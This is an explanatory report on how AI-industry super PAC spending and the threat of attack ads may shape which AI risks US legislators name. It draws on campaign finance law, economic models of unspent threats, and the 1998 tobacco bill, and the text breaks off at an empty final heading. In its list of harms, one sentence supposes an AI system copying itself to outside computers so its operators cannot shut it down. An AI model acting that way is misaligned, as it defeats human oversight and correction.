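# How electoral spending threats shape which AI risks legislators are willing to name

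## Super PACs, attack ads and what it means for a legislator to name an AI risk

Groups outside a candidate's campaign may spend unlimited amounts on advertising in United States elections. Since August 2025, artificial intelligence (AI) executives, investors and companies have funded networks of such groups, which support candidates who share the funders' views on AI regulation and attack some who do not. The Texas Tribune describes two main networks with opposing aims. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, wants lighter regulation and a single national framework in place of separate state laws. Public First, which has money from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards and continued state authority over AI. A legislator who warns of a danger from AI may therefore attract spending for or against them. Whether that prospect changes which dangers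 legislators talk about is unsettled, and answering the question requires some knowledge of campaign finance law and a clear idea of what would count as evidence.

### What outside groups may do

Electoral spending threats work mainly through super PACs, political action committees that may raise unlimited donations from people, companies and unions to spend on elections, but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs typically pay for independent expenditures, which are messages urging voters to elect or defeat a named candidate, made without the cooperation of that candidate or a party. An attack ad is an independent expenditure that urges defeat.

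Two court decisions in 2010 made super PACs possible. Federal law had until then barred companies and unions from using their own funds for independent expenditures, which pay for election messages not coordinated with a candidate. In January the Supreme Court struck down that ban by five votes to four in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (FEC), as the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) recounts. In March a federal appeals court decided *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, brought by a nonprofit that wanted to run election ads with individuals' money but faced a cap of $5,000 per donor per year. According to a summary by the FEC (2010), which administers campaign finance law, the judges reasoned that the Supreme Court had found no anti-corruption interest in limiting independent expenditures. Donations to a group that makes only independent expenditures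 therefore "cannot corrupt or create the appearance of corruption", so capping them violates the First Amendment. The judges upheld the requirement that such groups register and report their donors, because the public has an interest in knowing who pays for speech about a candidate.

In the 2026 cycle, a person may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election and a company may not give to candidates at all, but either may give a super PAC any amount. In June 2026 the Supreme Court also let political parties spend without limit in coordination with their candidates. Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026) quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion, which holds that campaign finance restrictions may not aim to prevent influence, gratitude or access. By that reasoning, proof that legislators change their words for fear of ads would not by itself justify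 limiting the ads.

The ban on coordination is narrower than its name suggests. The FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets out a three-part test covering who paid, what the message contains, and what passed between the payer and the campaign. A message counts as coordinated only if it meets all three parts. Under two exemptions, a group may use anything a candidate has made public, and a candidate may answer a group's policy questions as long as the answer leaves out campaign plans and needs. A super PAC can therefore lawfully ask every candidate in a primary for a position on AI, and a candidate can lawfully post the answer on a website for any super PAC to find. The Campaign Legal Center, which favors stricter rules, reports in *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) that FEC decisions now also let candidates work with super PACs on paid canvassing and on text messages that ask for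 donations.

### What they must disclose, and when

A super PAC must disclose its spending sooner than its donors. From the 20th day before an election, it must report independent expenditures of $1,000 or more within 24 hours, according to the FEC's *24-hour reports*. Earlier in the year, the threshold is $10,000 and the deadline is 48 hours. Each filing lists the payee, the amount, the purpose and the candidate the group supports or opposes. Donors of more than $200 appear only in the group's regular reports, which are due on a fixed schedule.

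A group that starts late enough can finish spending before the first of those reports is due. The Intercept (2026) found that three new super PACs in the 2026 Illinois primaries did not have to name their donors until the voting was over. The same thing happened in Kentucky, where Kentucky 4th PAC spent $6.5 million in the last weeks of Representative Thomas Massie's losing primary campaign. Petry (2026) includes that case among several in the Brennan Center for Justice's *Money in Politics Roundup*.

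Donors who want more privacy can give to a tax-exempt advocacy group affiliated with a super PAC, usually one organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Such a group may run issue ads, promote policies and spend on elections, as long as elections do not make up the majority of its work. It need not publish its donors, and outsiders do not learn how much it has raised or spent until it files an annual tax return, as Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* explains. When it buys ads for or against a candidate, it must report to the FEC and name anyone who gave more than $200 to further those ads. If it gives to a super PAC instead, the super PAC lists the nonprofit as the donor, and the original donors may remain unknown. Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network, had more than $50 million on hand in April 2026. Its one disclosed donor was Anthropic,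 which had given $20 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

The other network, Leading the Future, faces a complaint about how it reports its spending. Two of its super PACs, American Mission and Think Big, each reported paying nearly all their money to a single company, and both companies were formed shortly after the super PACs. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* argues that this unlawfully conceals who actually made the ads. No regulator has ruled on the allegation, and the FEC currently cannot, because it needs four members to approve an enforcement action and has two. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reported on December 2 that the commission has lacked a quorum since the spring of 2025 and has a backlog of more than 300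 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit for bringing them. The law stays in force, and the Justice Department can still prosecute crimes under it, as Garrett (2025), a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, points out. Super PACs therefore keep filing, and their filings remain the best evidence of who spent what against whom, although the commission cannot currently punish false ones.

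The motive behind the ads is hard to infer from their content. American Mission's television ad for Chris Gober, a Republican in an open Texas seat, presented him as a "Trump conservative", and its closest reference to AI was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China". Ads from both AI networks in a New York congressional primary dealt with immigration and health care. Voters had little reason to connect these ads with AI, but other politicians, who follow the filings and the groups' public statements, could easily do so. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, says in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) that sending a message to those politicians is a major aim of the spending.

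### Why primaries in safe seats matter most

A safe seat is one that the same party is nearly certain to win, so that party's primary effectively decides who holds it. Most seats in the House of Representatives are safe. In February 2026, David Wasserman of the Cook Political Report rated only 18 of 435 House races as toss-ups, and OPB's *Only a fraction of House seats are competitive* (2026) put the share that primaries would effectively decide above 90%. Cerrone (2026), in *Primary Voters Elect Most of Congress. They're Not Like Most Americans*, calculates that only 7% of eligible voters settled 87% of House races in 2024. His organization, Unite America, campaigns to replace party primaries, but the Cook and OPB figures also suggest that primaries decide most House races.

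Outside money can sway a primary more easily than a general election. Most voters can go by party in a general election, but the candidates in a primary all belong to the same party, many are unknown, and a few thousand votes can separate them. The political scientist Robert Boatright, quoted in Axios' *Supreme Court supercharges the death of competitive districts* (2026), warns that a crowded primary in a safe seat can produce a winner who is "beholden to some special interest". Gober's race fits that description. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf, and he won the nomination. The primary is often the only election that a sitting member of Congress could plausibly lose. Michigan Public's *How single-party primary elections are reshaping Congress* (2026) reports that in 2026 Republican primary voters in Indiana, Kentucky and Louisiana removed state and federal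 lawmakers who had crossed President Trump.

However, those defeats owed a good deal to the president, and money does not reliably win primaries. In the 2026 Texas Senate race, Senator John Cornyn and the groups behind him far outspent the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, but Paxton won the Republican runoff. Both men were already well known. Advertising probably counts for more when voters have never heard of the candidates, so its effect is likely to be easier to see in open House seats and state legislative races.

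### The harms that legislators name

Legislators who speak about AI mostly speak about eight kinds of harm:

- Catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI to cause mass harm. Someone with no laboratory training might follow a chatbot's instructions and produce a dangerous virus.
- Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. A system might copy itself to outside computers so that its operators cannot shut it down.
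- Labor displacement, the loss of jobs or wages because AI does the work. An insurer might replace its claims staff with software.
- Harm to children. A companion chatbot might encourage a depressed teenager to hurt himself.
- Deepfakes and scams. A caller might use a cloned voice to convince a grandmother that her grandson needs bail money. Politicians are targets too: in the Kentucky primary, a group opposed to Massie ran an ad with AI-generated images of him holding hands with Democratic congresswomen.
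- Discrimination. A hiring program that learned from a company's past choices might mark down applicants from one ethnic group.
- Energy use and data centers. A family's electricity bill might rise because the local utility has to build power lines for a new data center.
- Losing to China. Chinese companies might overtake American ones, and China's armed forces might gain from the lead.

The China argument differs in kind because the harm comes from building too little AI or building it too slowly. Legislators usually use it to argue for fewer rules, though some use it to argue for more. Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat with support from the Public First side, wants strategic controls on the export of advanced chips to keep China behind. Energy concerns can also support either position. Allred worries that data centers will pass their costs on to working people, while Jace Yarbrough, a Texas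 Republican with support from American Mission, argues that restrictions on American energy production would give China the advantage. Counting how often politicians mention energy or China would miss this difference between the two men.

Funders also don't have the same stake in every item on the list. Talk of catastrophic misuse or loss of control tends to lead toward duties on the companies that build the most powerful models, such as New York's requirement that they report safety incidents. Talk of scams can lead to penalties for scammers, which cost those companies little. Pressure from a funder might therefore change the mix of harms a legislator mentions without reducing how much the legislator says about AI.

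### Naming, proposing and voting

Naming a risk means stating publicly, in a hearing, speech, letter, campaign or bill, that AI may cause a particular harm. Proposing a rule means backing a specific legal duty or limit, usually by sponsoring a bill. Only voting can change the law, and legislators' votes may not match the risks they name or the rules they propose. A senator might tell a hearing that chatbots endanger children and sponsor a bill to require age checks, then vote a year later for a large budget bill with a clause that overrides state chatbot laws (known as federal preemption). Her vote would conflict with her speeches and her bill, so a study of only one of the three would misjudge her.

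Money could affect some of a legislator's acts, such as votes, without affecting others, such as speeches. A company that cares only about the law has little reason to punish a speech that does not lead to legislation, and a legislator under pressure may use strong words as a substitute for a vote. A funder who thinks that speeches build public demand for regulation has a reason to step in earlier. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told The Texas Tribune that the AI money "will certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote". So far Congress has held few votes that could test this. Members have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, and by the spring of 2026 all of them had stalled. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, described the main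 dispute as whether to spend much time on federal AI legislation at all. Most of the observable behavior is therefore speech, and evidence that money does not change speech would not show whether it changes votes or prevents them.

### Where naming leaves a record

Hearing transcripts record legislators' exact words and the date they said them. But they cover only committee members, and the chair chooses the subject and most of the witnesses, so a member's silence may only mean that the topic never came up. Legislators choose the topics of their own floor speeches. In March 2026, for example, Representative Julie Johnson of Texas used one to praise AI's promise and call for a regulatory framework. However, few people listen to these speeches, and members can add text to the printed record that they never spoke.

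A letter to a company or agency often has a dozen or more signatures, so it helps identify who will join in a warning. It doesn't show which of the harms it lists persuaded a given signer, and outsiders can't see which letters a member declined to sign. Bills are more precise because their drafters have to define the harm and the remedy. But introducing a bill is easy, and many legislators who talk about a risk never write one about it.

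Campaign material is the source most closely tied to campaign money. According to The Texas Tribune, many of the candidates whom AI super PACs support express enthusiasm for AI on their websites, and those pages can be aimed at funders as much as at voters. Candidates can also rewrite them overnight. Sometimes it is unclear who wrote the material. On Allred's site, a chatbot in the form of his puppy answered questions about his AI policies, and Johnson, his opponent in the runoff, accused it of spreading misinformation about his record.

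None of these records covers the private conversations in which a staff member advises dropping a paragraph. If fear of electoral spending changes what legislators say, much of the change would happen in those conversations.

### Why silence proves nothing by itself

Measuring the effect of spending threats would require knowing what a legislator would have said about AI if no group had been ready to spend money on the subject. Nobody can observe that directly, and a legislator may keep quiet about a risk for at least four reasons: they fear an attack, do not believe in the risk, do not know about it, or think voters do not care.

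These explanations for silence predict different patterns. If the cause is fear, members who used to name a harm should stop or soften their language after the threat appears, and the change should be larger among those facing a serious primary than among those retiring. If the cause is disbelief, the silence should have begun before the money arrived. If it is ignorance, members should start naming the harm after a good briefing or a well-publicized accident. If it is voters' indifference, silence should be common in all kinds of districts, including those where no one has threatened to spend, and should become less common as public concern grows. The explanations overlap, since a briefing from an affiliated nonprofit may be the source of a legislator's disbelief.

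Comparing the candidates whom AI groups support with those they don't is also difficult because the groups choose whom to support. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks they back people who already agree with them: "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits." If he is right, a backed candidate's friendly words about AI may have attracted the money rather than resulted from it. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center expects a wider effect, in which policymakers who receive nothing from the groups "may be afraid of making them angry". Neither man was reporting a measurement, but their views are compatible, because Roberts is describing the candidates who get the money and Vandewalker is describing the officials who watch it being spent.

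The same reasoning applies to money from the safety side. A candidate who hopes for help from Public First may talk more about catastrophic misuse than he otherwise would, or not say that he thinks such fears are overblown. Readers can check for either by looking at his earlier statements.

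## How a threat to spend can work when little money is spent

Economists have puzzled for half a century over why American politics attracts so little money. Gordon Tullock raised the question in 1972, when campaigns cost about $200 million and government decisions worth hundreds of billions of dollars were at stake. US sugar producers are a common example: federal subsidies and trade barriers brought them a net gain of over $1 billion in 1998, while their political action committees (PACs) gave $2.8 million in that two-year election cycle. Perhaps the contributions had little to do with the policy, or perhaps legislators also respond to money that a group could spend against them but never does. If they do, counting only actual spending would miss much of the money's effect.

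### The iceberg model

In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, Chamon and Kaplan (2013) model how money could influence candidates without being spent. Earlier economists mostly treated a contribution as a deal between a donor and the candidate who receives it. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, the donor's offer also depends on what the opponent does, so a group can promise to fund a candidate's rival if the candidate refuses to cooperate.

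The model has one race, two candidates and one interest group. The group announces its offers, the candidates decide at the same moment how far to support the group's policy, and the group then pays whatever its offers require. The candidates care only about winning. They cannot credibly change their positions on major ideological questions, but they can bend on a narrow policy that the group wants and voters dislike. Advertising also moves voters. Candidate A wins if

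b + ε + W(τA) − W(τB) + mA − mB > 0

Here b is A's initial lead and ε is a random swing in opinion. The terms τA and τB measure how much each candidate supports the group. W is the effect of that support on voters, which is always negative because they dislike it, and mA and mB are the amounts spent for each candidate.

Suppose the race is close and the most the group can give is $10,000. It tells each candidate that if she alone refuses its demand, it will give the full amount to her rival. Each candidate then gives way until the votes she loses by conceding equal the votes she could lose if her rival received the $10,000. Both make the same concession, so their odds of winning don't change, and the group spends nothing. The candidates would have done equally well if both had refused, but neither could count on the other to do so. Chamon and Kaplan's early draft, *Political Threats and Patterns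 of Campaign Contributions* (2004), compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma.

In a lopsided race the group does pay. It might give the favorite $2,000 and threaten to give her opponent $10,000 if she withholds support. She then concedes as much as a $12,000 gift would have bought without the threat. The weaker candidate receives nothing but still concedes about $8,000 worth, because the group could otherwise give the favorite more. The group has spent $2,000 for concessions worth about $20,000. The model predicts that the group will pay in more races as its stake in the policy grows relative to voters' dislike of that policy.

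The model predicts that a lower limit on giving weakens a group's threat, so the group may give more and get less for it. Chamon and Kaplan therefore expected the 2010 court decisions on independent spending to increase interest groups' influence, even though large groups might end up spending less.

On AI, the concession could be silence about a risk, or a milder warning than the legislator would otherwise give. Silence loses her some support among voters who worry about AI, and the more they worry, the less a given threat can get her to hold back.

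To test the model, Chamon and Kaplan looked at PAC contributions in House races from 1984 to 1990. They classed a PAC as a special interest group if it gave between 25% and 75% of its money to each party, and as partisan otherwise. Standard models imply that special interests should give equally to both sides of a very close race. But in races won with 51% of the vote or less, only 7.4% of special interest money went to offsetting gifts to both candidates. Special interest PACs also gave more to easy winners than to candidates in the closest races, averaging about $182,000 and $138,000 per candidate in 2010 dollars. Partisan PACs gave easy winners less, $112,000 compared with $202,000 for candidates in the closest races.

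These figures fit the model, but they record gifts, so the threats have to be inferred. A PAC that only wanted meetings with future officeholders would also favor easy winners. Chamon and Kaplan left out independent expenditures, which were small in the 1980s but are now the usual way to attack a legislator. They also modeled only general elections, although they note that groups often punish members of Congress in primaries.

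### The case that money buys little

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, give a simpler answer to Tullock's puzzle: donors give little because contributions bring them little in return. Most campaign money comes from individuals, whose average gift in the 2000 elections was about $115. They probably give for the same reasons they give to charity, and few can expect a favor in return. Companies also don't behave as if contributions bring large returns. Some 40% of Fortune 500 firms had no PAC, and only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit.

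Their evidence on votes is even stronger. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and congressional voting, and in three out of four tests the money had no statistically significant effect or an effect opposite to the expected one. They also analyzed the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce gave House members for their votes from 1978 to 1994. With simple controls, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points on a 100-point scale, while a change in the party holding the seat moved the score by more than 30. When they compared each legislator only with his or her own record in other years, the effect of contributions disappeared.

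They also object to theories in which a group gets large favors for little money. If a small reserve could do this, other firms and groups would rush to build their own, and the bargain would vanish. *What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?* (Ansolabehere, 2013) describes such returns as an extreme case, in which a single firm faces many politicians who compete for its support. The predicted competition has partly appeared in AI politics, where Public First raised money to oppose Leading the Future. But a rival group may not raise as much money or help in the same races.

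The voting studies are weaker evidence against the iceberg model than they may seem, because they compare legislators who received more money with legislators who received less. If all of them face the same threat, those who received nothing may comply as fully as the rest, and the comparison will show no effect. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that money has little influence. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) compare that mistake to a police force deciding that guns matter little in robberies because robbers seldom fire them. But if both theories predict weak links between contributions and votes, those links don't support the iceberg model either.

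Kalla and Broockman avoided the problem with a randomized experiment on access. In 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, sought meetings with 191 House members of one party about a bill to ban a chemical. The CREDO members who had agreed to attend in each district were all campaign donors. The emailed requests called them donors in a randomly chosen third of the offices and constituents in the rest, but were otherwise identical. The member of Congress or the chief of staff was available in 12.5% of the offices told about donors and 2.4% of the others. With other senior staff included, the shares were 18.8% and 5.5%.

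Those percentages rest on small numbers. Someone from the top two ranks attended for eight of 64 offices in one group and three of 127 in the other. The two groups were about equally likely to grant some meeting (48% and 43%), so the word "donors" mainly raised the rank of the person who came. The email never claimed that the donors had given to that member. Kalla and Broockman suggest that an office might be hoping for a first contribution or trying to keep one from an opponent, though the experiment cannot separate these motives. It also does not show that access changed any decision. Only nine members added their names to the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and the House never voted on it.

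### How many legislators one fund can threaten

The iceberg model covers a single race, but a fund that threatens a whole legislature may not have enough money to carry out every threat. Chamon and Kaplan estimated how large the sugar industry's threats might have been. Eleven of its PACs had at least $10,000 in reserve. Had each threatened to give $10,000 to the opponent of any uncooperative member, every House winner would have faced $110,000 in threatened spending, or $48 million across 435 seats. That is about 40 times what those PACs gave. The sugar PACs together held only about $800,000, enough to carry out the full threat in roughly seven races, so the threat to the other 428 members depended on most of them not testing it.

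Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 legislators privately worry about an AI risk and that each would gain 0.2 points of support by naming it in public. A fund that opposes such statements can afford to attack five legislators, chosen at random from those who speak, and each attack lowers its target's support by 3 points. If N legislators speak, and N is at least five, each has a 5/N chance of being attacked and an expected loss of 15/N points. If fewer than five speak, the fund attacks them all and each loses 3 points.

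| Legislators who speak | Expected loss (points) | Gain (points) | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | −2.8 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 75 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.2 | +0.05 |

The break-even point is 75 speakers. Silence is stable because anyone who speaks alone loses 2.8 points. Open speech by all 100 is also stable because a member who falls silent gives up a small gain. Between these two outcomes, the number of speakers tends to move away from 75. If 60 members speak, each expects to lose 0.25 points and gain 0.2, so some stop, which raises the risk for the rest. The same legislators with the same beliefs could therefore all speak or all stay quiet, depending on what each expects of the others. A joint letter with 80 signatures could move them from silence to speech, even if no signer would have spoken alone.

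The fund spends nothing when everyone is silent. It spends the most when everyone speaks, paying for five attacks without changing anyone's behavior.

The break-even point depends on salience, meaning how much voters care about the issue. If naming the risk gains 0.5 points instead of 0.2, 30 speakers are enough. If it gains only 0.1, the break-even point rises to 150, more than the number of legislators who share the worry, and silence becomes the only stable outcome. Counter-spending can also lower the break-even point. If a rival fund restores 2 of the 3 points that each target loses, it falls to 25. A lone speaker would still lose more than she gained unless the rival restored more than 2.8 points. Help for the first few speakers may therefore do more than the same help later.

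A fund could do better than choosing targets at random by publishing a ranked list of legislators and promising to attack the five highest-ranked who speak. The top five know they would be attacked if they spoke, so they keep quiet. Numbers six to ten realize they would be next, so they keep quiet too, and so on down the list until nobody speaks. This works only if legislators believe the fund will carry out its threat and fail to act together. It also assumes that losing 3 points frightens every legislator equally, but a member who wins her primaries by 40 points has less to fear.

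### Reputation and the issues that never come up

Political scientists studied unspoken threats well before economists modeled them. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) sets out four conditions for a threat to work. The target must know what is expected of him, regard the threatened penalty as a real loss, care more about that loss than about what he would give up by complying, and believe that the other side will follow through. In the paper's example, a president threatens to campaign against a congressman for opposing his program, but the threat fails if the congressman thinks the president's hostility would help him win reelection.

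Bachrach and Baratz treat carrying out a threat as a sign that it did not work on its target. Doing so may still frighten others, which is one reason the crypto super PAC Fairshake's spending to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown could matter to senators it left alone. But an attack can also reduce the attacker's power. It may harden the resistance of people who identify with the target, or show that the punishment is bearable. Threats also lose force when a group repeats them and never carries them out. The campaign against Alex Bores in New York could have had any of these effects, and the amount spent on it is not enough to show which.

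Bachrach and Baratz were especially interested in what they called nondecision-making, "the practice of limiting the scope of actual decision-making to 'safe' issues". School administrators in a small town that researchers called Springdale had serious grievances but kept them to themselves. Nobody had ruled against the administrators, but they knew the views of the town's rural leaders and could guess how they would respond to a complaint.

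Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution, which Lukes discusses at length in *Power* (2005), applied this idea to a large company. Crenson compared two neighboring Indiana steel cities with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago passed a pollution control law in 1949, but Gary did not act until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organization. In Gary, a strong party organization ran the politics, and one company, U.S. Steel, had built the city and was responsible for its prosperity.

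U.S. Steel did not campaign against clean air. Its executives agreed that pollution was terrible and took no position on what to do. One frustrated activist recalled, "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!" Crenson concluded that the company's reputation was enough to keep the issue from coming up for years. When the prospect of state or federal action finally forced it onto the agenda, local officials wrote a law that took account of the company's interests without the company having to ask. Interviews with political leaders in 51 cities similarly indicated that air pollution tended to do poorly as an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Leaders who concentrated on attracting business also tended to neglect dirty air, which suggests that one topic can crowd out another without any threat.

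Nondecisions are hard to study because a researcher cannot observe something that did not happen. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, argued that research on them needs data that are hard or impossible to get, and that even the obtainable data cannot show who holds power. He also recalled a study of Seattle in which businessmen reputed to run the city mostly favored a proposed anti-union law but were afraid to say so publicly, and the proposal lost. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, criticized the concept for lumping together hidden control by particular people and the general bias of a community's rules and habits.

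Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a nondecision is invisible, but argued that a researcher can observe the grievance beneath it and the pressures that suppress it. Lukes requires anyone who alleges hidden power to give a reason to think that people would otherwise have acted differently, and to identify the mechanism that stopped them. Crenson meets the first requirement by comparing Gary with a similar city that did act on air pollution. Lukes admits that Gary is an easy case, because hardly anyone wants to breathe poisonous air if cleaning it would not eliminate jobs, and that evidence of this sort is never conclusive.

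AI is a harder case, because a legislator who keeps quiet about a risk may not believe in it. For such cases Lukes recommends watching what people do when the pressure lifts, as it did for Czechs in 1968. The pressure on a member of Congress similarly eases when the filing deadline for her primary passes and she has no challenger. If she starts to name a risk the following week, fear explains her earlier silence better than disbelief does.

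### Five explanations and what each predicts

Debnam's complaint applies to AI money too, since "influence" could refer to several processes. In deterrence, a legislator stays silent or softens a statement for fear that outside money will fund an attack. In selection, money changes who holds office but not what any given officeholder says. Chamon and Kaplan make a related distinction between giving to influence a candidate's positions and giving to influence who wins.

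In message-setting, legislators repeat the risks named in ads, endorsements and briefings, which can happen even if no one is afraid. Hall and Deardorff (2006) describe lobbying as a kind of subsidy, in which groups give legislators information, political intelligence and labor that would be costly for the legislators to produce themselves. A member with no AI specialist on staff may take a list of dangers from whoever sends a clear briefing. The access that Kalla and Broockman measured would make such briefings easier to deliver.

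The other two processes work against a threat. Backlash occurs when spending draws attention to the issue or the target and makes naming the risk more rewarding, much as presidential hostility might help the congressman in Bachrach and Baratz's example. Counter-spending is money from the opposing side that offsets a threat or rewards those who defy it.

| Explanation | Speech | Votes | Spending |
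|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Members who used to name a risk stop or soften their words, especially if they fear a primary | Members side with the funder, or leaders avoid a vote | Little, apart from an occasional conspicuous attack |
| Selection | Sitting members talk as before, and newly elected ones talk differently | Individual records hold steady while totals shift after elections | Heavy in open seats and close races |
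| Message-setting | Members name different risks, in wording that matches ads and briefings | Support grows for bills on the risks that groups promote | Mostly issue ads and briefings, with few attacks |
| Backlash | Members name the risk more often after an attack, starting with the target | Members oppose the funder more openly | Heavy and well publicized |
| Counter-spending | Members whom the rival group defends or courts name the risk more often | Members divide according to which side backs them | Both sides spend, often in the same races |

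Several of these patterns are easy to confuse. Low spending is consistent with both successful deterrence and a group's lack of interest in the race, so it is weak evidence of deterrence unless a legislator's words have also changed. An attack in an open primary could be meant both to influence who wins and to warn sitting members. Backlash and counter-spending could both lead legislators to talk more about a risk after an attack. If counter-spending is responsible, the increase should be concentrated among the members it supports, whereas a backlash should also appear among members who have no prospect of help from anyone.

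## Tobacco money and the defeat of the 1998 Senate tobacco bill

In June 1998 the US Senate blocked a bill that would have raised cigarette prices and put tobacco under federal regulation. The industry had just spent about $40 million on advertising against it, and reporters learned that a senior Republican had told colleagues the companies would run more ads to help senators who voted no. Funders and legislators usually keep such offers private. This one led to a legal complaint, a sworn denial and a record of which ads ran in which states, so the spending can be compared with the reported promise. Researchers have also studied whether tobacco contributions change legislators' votes, and they disagree.

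### What the bill would have done

The bill grew out of lawsuits by state attorneys general, who wanted tobacco companies' internal documents, as a Nebraska senator explained in the Congressional Record (1998). In 1997 the two sides agreed on a $368 billion settlement, in which the companies accepted measures against youth smoking in return for limits on lawsuits. The settlement needed an act of Congress to take effect.

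Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican, wrote a much tougher version. His bill would have cost cigarette makers $516 billion over 25 years, left them more exposed to lawsuits and penalized them if teen smoking did not fall, according to Time. It would have added $1.10 to the price of a pack. *Key Vote 105th Congress* (1998), from the congressional vote database Voteview, also lists sections on advertising and the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill 19 to 1. The companies had supported the 1997 settlement but opposed McCain's bill.

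### The ads and the votes

Five tobacco companies began advertising in March. A Wall Street Journal story, attached to an FEC complaint by the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids (1998), reported that the ads ran in 30 to 50 television markets, including states whose senators seemed to be leaning toward the bill. The $40 million campaign cost nearly three times what health insurers had spent on the "Harry and Louise" ads against President Clinton's health plan. In the Congressional Record, one of the bill's defenders put the cost at $100 million, but said he was repeating what he had been told. The US Chamber of Commerce ran its own ads against the lawyers who stood to profit from the bill, as California Healthline's *TOBACCO*, a news digest, noted in May. Supporters of the bill had little money to reply, and Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids said no one could counter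 the companies on their scale.

Ending debate in the Senate, a step known as cloture, takes 60 votes. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1998) shows that a cloture vote on the amended bill failed on June 11, with 43 in favor and 56 against. Another failed on June 17, with 57 in favor, three short, and 42 against. The Senate then voted 53 to 46 on a budget objection that sent the bill back to committee, where its supporters expected it to stay, California Healthline reported. The only Democrats who voted against cloture on June 17 were Wendell Ford of Kentucky and Charles Robb of Virginia, both from tobacco states. Among Republicans, 14 voted for it, 40 voted against it and one was absent.

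Support for cloture rose by 14 votes in six days while the ads aired. Senators also use cloture votes to bargain over amendments, so the increase doesn't show that the ads failed, but it does make the final count a poor measure of how many senators the industry had persuaded.

### The reported promise

Republican senators met privately on June 17, hours before the vote. The Wall Street Journal reported that Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, who chaired the party's Senate campaign committee, told them that the industry would run television ads supporting those who voted to kill the bill. Time reported that he had also made this point to the majority leader, Trent Lott, and concluded, "We can walk away from this." The Washington Post quoted an unnamed tobacco ally as saying that the companies had assured Republican lawmakers they would spend more before election day.

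McConnell told the Journal that such ads "would generally be helpful" to senators who had opposed the bill as a tax increase. His press secretary called the remark "a statement of the obvious", according to a newspaper story reposted by the Media Awareness Project as *Big Tobacco Accused of Linking GOP Senators' Votes, TV Ads*. In a sworn statement to the FEC, McConnell denied having arranged, coordinated or directed any of the industry's advertising. He also complained of "many inaccurate accounts" of the meeting but declined to say what was wrong with them, citing the constitutional protection for senators' legislative discussions. He did not clearly deny having told colleagues to expect the ads.

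The reported offer was a promise of protection, while Chamon and Kaplan's iceberg model mostly concerns money for a legislator's rival. Both kinds of support depend on how the legislator behaves, but protection is worth most to senators who expect voters to dislike their vote. If McConnell made the offer, he probably thought some colleagues were worried about being blamed.

The companies' later spending only partly fits the promise. An advertising tracker, whose figures McConnell's lawyers submitted, estimated that the companies spent about $8 million on television ads against tobacco legislation between the vote and September 20. They then ran none in the 75 largest media markets before the November election. Lawyers at the FEC compared the spending in each state with the senators' votes. Six states received 68% of the money:

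| State | Ad spending, July and August 1998 | Senator seeking reelection | Vote on cloture | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | $1.29 million | Arlen Specter (Republican) | Absent | Won |
| Illinois | $1.20 million | Carol Moseley-Braun (Democrat) | For | Lost |
| New York | $0.80 million | Alfonse D'Amato (Republican) | For | Lost |
| Washington | $0.79 million | Patty Murray (Democrat) | For | Won |
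| Ohio | $0.75 million | None (open seat) | – | Republican won |
| Georgia | $0.53 million | Paul Coverdell (Republican) | Against | Won |

Eight Republicans seeking reelection had voted against cloture. The companies spent about $1.6 million in five of those senators' states, roughly a fifth of the total, and nothing in the other three. None of the ads described anyone as a candidate, and the few references to elections were general. The FEC's lawyers concluded that the spending was apparently not tied directly to senators' positions on the bill, and advised the commission to close the case.

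These figures have at least three possible explanations. The companies may never have made a firm promise. They may have made one and then found that too few voters were angry for any senator to need help. Or the complaint, which came within two weeks of the vote, may have made them more careful. The iceberg model would predict the second explanation, but the spending record does not show which of the three is correct.

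Senators' votes give some evidence against a strong effect. Of the 13 Republicans who were seeking reelection that year and voted on June 17, five supported cloture, compared with nine of the other 41. If fear of the industry's ads had been the main influence, the senators seeking reelection should have been more likely than the others to side with the companies. But the groups are small, and senators seeking reelection also had reason to fear looking friendly to the tobacco industry.

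### What else killed the bill

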